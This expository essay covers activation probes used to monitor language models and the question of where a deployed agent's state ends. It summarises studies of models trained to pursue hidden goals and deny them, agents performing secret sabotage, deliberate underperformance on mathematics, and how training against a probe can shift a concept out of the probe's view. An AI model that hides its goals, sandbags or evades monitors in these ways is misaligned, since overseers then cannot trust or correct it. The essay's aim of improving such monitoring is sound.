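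Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one earlier that year. One first chooses a class V of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If V contains every possible predictor, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information. For example, a reader who can't break a cipher learns nothing about the plan in an encrypted message until someone decrypts it.

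The parity machine gives a simpler case. Suppose the inputs are random strings of ten bits, and V contains only classifiers that add up the bits with fixed weights and convert the sum to a probability. No single bit is related to the parity, and the best such classifier does no better than a coin toss. The string therefore has zero usable information about its parity for these classifiers, though it determines the parity completely. If a machine computes the parity and stores it as a number, the same kind of classifier can get the full one bit of information from that number. A forward pass can likewise compute a property that is hard to work out from the words and store it in a form that a simple classifier can use.

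The inequality also assumes the model is known, but a monitor that reads only text usually has no access to the weights. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text showed which model was lying. The activations reflected a difference in the weights, and a classifier that read them told the models apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

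### A linear probe by hand

The simplest classifier for activations is a linear probe, which one can build in four steps:

1. Collect texts and label them, for example by whether the user asks for help with a cyberattack.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activation vector x at a chosen layer and token.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b high for the attacks and low for the rest.
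4. For a new text, compute p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and raise an alarm if p is above a threshold.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Two attacks give (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two harmless requests give (0, 1) and (2, 1). Neither number alone separates the attacks from the harmless requests, because both groups include a vector whose first number is 2 and a vector whose second number is 1.

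One way to choose w is to subtract the harmless average from the attack average, which gives (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). Putting the boundary halfway between the averages gives b = −5.5. The attacks then score 1.5 and 3.5, and the harmless requests score −4.5 and −0.5. A new request with the vector (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 − 5.5 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. More often, researchers use a program to adjust w and b to reduce the error on the training examples.

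Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the probe still adds little computation because the model has already produced them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a network needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Examples of serious misbehavior may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes to detect spam and dishonesty. Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Having a language model write variations of the positive examples also helped, but adding too many variations made the probes worse.

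### Which numbers to read

An engineer building a probe has to decide which part of the model's state to read, and the choice of layer matters because different layers represent the same words differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations for each emotion to get a direction for it. In one test, a user says that they have taken Tylenol and all their pain is gone. Changing the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 increased activation along the "terrified" direction in later layers but made no clear difference in early ones.

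A monitor can read activations from every layer instead of relying on one. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that read every layer missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more.

The token position a monitor reads also matters, because a token's activations can't depend on anything after it. Sofroniew and colleagues correlated emotion scores before Claude's reply with those in the reply. The correlation was 0.59 at the punctuation mark ending the user's message and 0.87 at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They used only eight prompts, but it makes sense that activations at the last position before the reply would predict it better.

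A probe on the prompt can't tell apart two replies to the same prompt, because the prompt's activations are the same in both runs. It can at best estimate how likely each kind of reply is. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues generated 50 replies to each of six versions of a prompt that tempted Claude to commit blackmail. Prompts with higher "desperate" scores tended to produce more blackmail. A monitor would have to read the replies to find out which ones contained it.

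This causes a problem in training, because people usually label whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Their activations are identical over the shared part, so ordinary training pushes the probe toward predicting a 50 percent chance of harm there. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training loss toward the tokens the probe scores highest. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with little increase in loss, while a confident false alarm still increases the loss a lot.

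A probe that scores every token also needs a way to combine the scores. If ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and 990 ordinary tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.94, and the attack disappears. Taking the highest score would find it. But if one ordinary token in 100,000 scores that high by accident, a text of a million tokens will almost certainly set off a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues use a moving average,

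eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the latest score and α sets how quickly older scores fade. The monitor then has a state of its own, which is the single number e.

After each action by an AI agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores. The question makes the model compute something about its earlier actions that it might not have computed otherwise. The question's wording changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion weights or more.

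### Probes on real traffic

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short texts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to a million tokens with an attack hidden among code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text.

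| | Flash, reading text | Probe: average of all tokens | Probe: highest-scoring tokens | Probe: best ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 6.06% | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.65% | 47.56% | 38.52% | 42.46% |
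| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 6.18% | 38.14% | 2.64% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, and the probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged most harmless long prompts. A probe that averaged within short windows and used the highest-scoring window avoided both problems, but it missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower overall error than any probe, although the paper says at one point that one of the probes outperforms all the language models tested. The probes' main advantage is their lower cost. When a probe decided the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Flash, the combination had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

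Anthropic's system works similarly. A linear probe scores each conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, and suspicious conversations go to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

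Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe may therefore catch attacks that a text classifier misses, even if it is no more accurate overall. However, their probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the text classifiers did.

Both systems look for misuse by users, which is often visible in the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 paper on conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, similarly found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models. Probes might have a larger advantage when the model itself is hiding something.

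### Catching an agent that hides a task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret one as well. They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations, labeled by whether the model made a statement that it had reason to believe was false. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor using Kimi K3 did.

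The comparison probably favors the probes, because the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, the instructions it received at the start. If the secret task was in those instructions, the activations could have carried information from them. Some of the probes' advantage would then come from access to more text rather than from reading activations.

For the models with hidden goals, a simpler method based on output probabilities detected lies about as well as a probe of the models' inner layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The median AUROC over eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for their main probe.

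In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run. They asked four models to judge who was in the wrong in stories from online forums, and hinted at which answer the user preferred. A monitor then had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor consisted of small added weights that switched on after the answer and could use everything in the cache.

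Monitors trained on the original conversation had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Putting the same words into a different format, which changes the activations, gave scores of 0.95 to 0.97, and paraphrasing the stories gave 0.87 to 0.91. The original run improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014, though it often helped more on stories where paraphrasing had changed the answer the model gives without the hint.

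This suggests that much of what the monitor needs is still present after a rerun in a somewhat different context. It doesn't show that text alone is nearly as good, because every version went through the same model with the same weights. Oldfield and colleagues also rebuilt the "original" cache from the saved tokens, and found that using the live cache instead made almost no difference. A company could therefore run such a monitor later on saved text.

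### Does a detected feature last?

A probe that detects fear at one token doesn't show whether the model still represents fear a hundred tokens later. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions are mostly local and track the emotion relevant to the next few words. When a text described one person as calm and another as afraid, activation along the matching direction rose at each description. When the text later mentioned the calm person again, activation along the "calm" direction rose again in the later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low.

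They also looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. A probe trained for this picked the right one of 15 emotions between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, versus 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They concluded that any lasting emotional state is either encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read or implicit in the keys and values.

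*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what should count as an individual mind in a language model, emphasizes the keys and values more. It argues that features which attention carries across many tokens are lasting states similar to beliefs and intentions. The two views are compatible as descriptions of the mechanism, because the feature comes and goes in the newest vector while the cache keeps the entries for the word "afraid". A monitor that reads only the latest token will stop detecting the fear when the feature fades, even though the model can still retrieve it from the cache.

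A monitor can also keep its own record of past activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that breaks activations into features and keeps a running total of each, with some totals fading slowly. On a text that joined exam questions from four subjects, the slow-fading totals stayed similar within a subject and shifted when the subject changed. This shows that activations contain enough information to track the topic, but the running totals are stored in the tool, not in the model.

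Whether a feature appears can also depend on the persona a model adopts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on the free plan. Their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It flagged only 2 percent of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. The weights were the same in both cases, so the tendency was still there, but the probe detected it only in the context that triggered it. An audit that doesn't include that context could therefore miss the tendency.

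The researchers suggest that the free-plan persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. In that case, the probe's AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behavior. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the probe hard to test. If a missed lie can count as a sincere denial, researchers need separate evidence of what the model represents. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such evidence in the mathematics case with another tool that reads activations.

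### Surface cues and moving targets

A probe can score well by learning something that merely accompanies the behavior. If all the deceptive examples in the training data are formal and all the honest ones are casual, the probe may learn to detect formality. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain pairs of honest and deceptive examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding four writing styles to the training data made the probes work on styles that weren't in it. Even then, they detected whether the model had been told to deceive, not whether it had deceived anyone.

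Even a probe with a high AUROC may not have identified malicious content. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 as an example.

Even a correctly identified feature can be misleading. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in its Mythos model, and the model became more aggressive. The features had apparently helped the model recognize and avoid risks. A monitor that treated them as signs of bad intent would have flagged the model for being cautious.

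Training a model until the probe stops raising alarms may not remove the concept the probe was detecting. According to Astral Codex Ten, if the concept helps the model earn reward, training can move it to a different direction instead. In the two-number example, the probe's weights were (2, 1). If training moved the attack feature to the direction (1, −2), adding any amount of it would leave the score unchanged, because 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0. The model could still act on the feature without the probe detecting it.

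FAR.AI, the research organization behind *Telling FIBS*, hopes that lie detectors will eventually be robust enough to use in training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), it reports promising early results but says that research hasn't reached that goal. For now, developers can keep a probe's scores out of training and use them only to check the trained model. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model that triggers the fewest alarms would still somewhat favor versions that the probe can't read accurately.

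## Where does the state of a deployed system end?

In a deployed chatbot or coding agent, the software around the model may load notes from earlier chats, search a document collection, run programs and send work to other copies of the model, all of which can affect what the model writes next. Whether the notes, documents, programs and other copies count as state depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Frazzoli's definition takes future input as given, and moving the boundary changes what counts as input.

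Suppose a user told a chatbot last month that she is allergic to nuts, and the software saved this in a memory file that it loads at the start of every chat. If the system is only the model and its context, the file is outside the system and its contents are input. If the system also includes the software's storage, the file is part of the state, because an earlier chat changed it and it will affect later chats.

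### Three boundaries

The table compares three boundaries. The narrowest contains the model and its current context. The next adds whatever the developer's software stores between requests. The widest also includes the computer the agent works on and any other model instances working on the same task. "Rule" means part of the fixed transition rule, like the weights.

| | Model and context | Plus stored data | Plus working environment |
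|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt that never changes | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| User's messages and public web pages | Input | Input | Input |
| Saved conversations and memory files | Input | State | State |
| Developer's document collection | Input | State, or rule if it never changes | State, or rule if it never changes |
| Summary that has replaced old context | State | State | State |
| Files and programs that tools act on | Input | Input | State |
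| Other model instances | Input | Input | State |

Once the software puts a document into the context, that copy is state under all three boundaries, even if someone later changes the original. A system prompt also counts as state if it differs between customers or changes during a run.

A saved conversation may not include everything the model needs to continue it. According to Google's *Interactions overview*, a developer can continue a stored Gemini conversation by sending its identifier, but this restores only the inputs and outputs. The developer has to send the tools, system instruction and generation settings again. Two requests with the same identifier can therefore start from different states.

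### Summaries that replace old context

When a task outgrows the context window, the software can summarize the old text instead of dropping it. Developers call this compaction. In OpenAI's version, the server produces an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens, and the developer can then delete everything before it. OpenAI doesn't intend people to read the item. xAI has a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude's version can summarize older turns while keeping the most recent ones word for word.

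After compaction, the model continues from the summary and whatever text remains. If a user said "never touch the payroll folder" and the summary leaves this out, the model is in the same state as if she had never said it. Someone reading the full transcript would wrongly assume the instruction was still in the context. Summarizing the transcript again might not reproduce the state, because the model that writes the summary could word it differently.

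The way compaction starts can also affect what survives. When OpenAI's server starts it automatically, the encrypted item preserves any tools the developer added during the conversation, but when the developer triggers it, the item leaves those tools out and the developer has to supply them again.

### Generating text and running tools

Pakniyat describes an agent as a hybrid automaton, a machine that changes step by step within a mode and can also switch between modes. The two modes here are text generation and tool execution, and a tool call switches the system from the first to the second. When the external program finishes, its output, y, enters the context in a single jump:

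s⁺ = Π_T(Φ(s, enc(y)))

Here s is the context before the jump and s⁺ is the context after it. The function enc turns the output into tokens, Φ adds them to the context, and Π_T again keeps only the last T tokens. A large output can therefore push out much of the earlier text. With GPT-2-small's window of 1,024 tokens, reading a file of 1,000 tokens would leave room for only 24 earlier tokens.

The tool's output depends on the state of the environment, which Pakniyat writes as x_env. Pakniyat gives no rule for how x_env changes and leaves a detailed treatment of agents to future work. A coding task shows why such a rule is needed. Suppose invoices issued late in the evening in New York carry the next day's date, and a developer asks an agent to fix this.

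1. **Generation.** The context contains the system prompt and the request. The model writes a call to run the program's tests.
2. **Tool execution.** The tests run, and their report adds 800 tokens to the context.
3. **Generation.** The model works out that the program prints times in UTC without converting them. It writes calls to correct the invoice code and to save a file, notes.md, which says that refunds have the same bug.
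4. **Tool execution.** The folder now has a corrected program and a new file, but the context gains only the words "2 files saved". The session ends, and the software discards the context.
5. **Generation, the next day.** A new context contains the system prompt and the message "Carry on with the date fixes". The model writes a call to read notes.md.
6. **Tool execution.** The note enters the context and the folder stays the same. The model can now start on the refunds.

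Writing the file changed the environment a lot and the context very little, but reading it changed only the context. A description of the whole system must include the current mode, the context, x_env, and a rule for how each tool call changes x_env.

Suppose a colleague had fixed the refunds overnight and updated the note. The second session would begin with exactly the same context. Under the narrowest boundary, the agent would be in the same state in both cases until it received the file's contents as input. Under the widest boundary, its state would already differ between the two cases when the session began, and the colleague's edit would count as an earlier input.

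The second session doesn't even need the same model. A model from another company could read notes.md and carry on.

### Is it enough to watch the model's inputs and outputs?

*Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, an online post, proposes that a simpler language model check every output before the software passes it on, and stop the system if the text seems to lead toward harmful behavior. The proposal assumes that "LLMs will have no state" and that no single pass is superintelligent. A dangerous plan would then have to develop in the text, where the checker could catch it before it reached the next pass.

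One commenter objects that models do have state. Developers add it deliberately, for example by retrieving documents or by continuing to train a model while people use it. A model's outputs can also influence the training data of later models, and an AI could use its environment as state in ways that would be nearly impossible to trace fully. A defender of the proposal replies that these are systems built around a model that still has no state of its own, and that tool use goes through text, so the checker only needs to see the model's inputs and outputs.

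The two sides draw different boundaries. For an ordinary transformer whose cache nobody has edited, the defender is right that notes.md can influence the second session only by entering the context. But the checker may not be able to tell from the text who wrote the note, or whether anyone has changed it since. To find out, it would need a record of earlier sessions and of changes to the folder, which would be a state of its own. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) argues more generally that a model's outputs can carry information between separate sessions when they return as inputs.

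Some consequences of a model's output also never return to it as input. If an agent writes a script that emails customers every night, the checker examines the script once. The emails sent three months later depend on the customer database at that time, and the script sends them without running the model again, so monitoring them requires watching the environment.

The checker may also see everything and still not understand it. Another commenter imagines a superintelligent model that outputs a drug formula, and a weaker model that has to check the drug for disastrous long-term side effects. The defender answers that this breaks the assumption about single passes. That answer seems too quick, because the formula could come from thousands of passes whose reasoning the weaker model could read but not judge.

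The proposal also requires that only plain text pass from one run to the next. Current interfaces don't meet this condition for outside developers, because they also pass encrypted reasoning and summaries. The companies that run the models can decrypt these items, so only a checker inside the company could read them.

### What to record

The information a log must contain depends on how someone wants to use it. In the table, "rereading" means finding out what happened, "replaying exactly" means running the model again and getting the same tokens, and "resuming" means continuing from where the run stopped with the same probabilities.

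| | Reread | Replay exactly | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including hidden reasoning and summaries | All | All inputs; outputs only as a check | All that remain in the context |
| Weights version | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Seed | No | Yes, if sampling is random | Only to get the same words, with the generator's position |
| Numerical environment | No | Yes, including batching | Only to avoid rounding differences |
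| Cache edits and deletions | No | Yes, with their timing | Yes, or the cache itself |
| Tool results | Yes | Yes, in order | Those still in the context |
| External files | If the log omits their contents | Starting copy, if tools run again | Copy from when the run stopped |

Most replay software for agents avoids the hardest requirements by playing back the model's recorded answers. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives the conditions for this to work. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the software around the model must be deterministic. The log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. The model itself doesn't have to be deterministic, because it doesn't run again.

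In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use such logs to test repairs. Their software can take some steps from the log and run others live with new code. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time. The benchmark used simulated models, so the results are evidence that the replay software works, but they provide little evidence about how real models would respond to a repair.

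Playing back a log also doesn't show that a model would give the same answers again, because the log supplies the answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) calls a successful replay in its strict mode "a proof that the run is reproducible", but this is true only of the surrounding software. Testing the model requires running it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a rerun chooses the same action, since hosted models can vary even at temperature zero. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

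Rerunning the model also creates a problem with tools, because the log has no result for a call that the model didn't make the first time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls, and resetting the environment between attempts. If someone reran the invoice task in the folder the agent had already fixed, the tests would pass and the agent might conclude there was nothing to do. *NovaFabric* (2026) will not start an exact replay if the recorded files or software image are missing, or if the software versions don't match and nobody has approved the difference.

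### What a customer can record

A developer using a commercial model can't record everything in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt the model's reasoning, so the developer can use it to resume a run but can't read it. OpenAI offers a summary on request, and Anthropic provides either a summary written by a different model or no readable text. The model can't resume from a summary with the same probabilities.

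Developers also have little control over sampling. Anthropic's current models reject any temperature other than the default, so developers can't request greedy decoding. OpenAI once gave developers more control through a seed setting. According to its *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, developers could also compare a "fingerprint" of the server's configuration, and if everything matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

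Even when the interface reports a setting, the value may be out of date. OpenAI lets developers change a model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but the response still shows the effort set in the original request. A log therefore has to include the change itself.

Companies also delete stored conversations. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives a default of 30 days for individual responses, but OpenAI keeps those in a saved conversation longer. Google keeps paying developers' Gemini interactions for 55 days and other developers' for one day. The stored conversations can include the results that tools returned, but not the folder that the tools changed on the developer's own computer, which the developer has to save separately.

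Encrypted reasoning also makes some experiments harder. To find out whether a tool result influenced a decision, an investigator might edit the result and let the model continue. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such edits to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes any reasoning that came after the edited text. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. The edited run therefore has a different tool result and also lacks some of the original reasoning. An outside investigator can compare it with a run that has the original tool result but lacks the same reasoning. This isolates the effect of the tool result, but only for a model that has lost part of its state.
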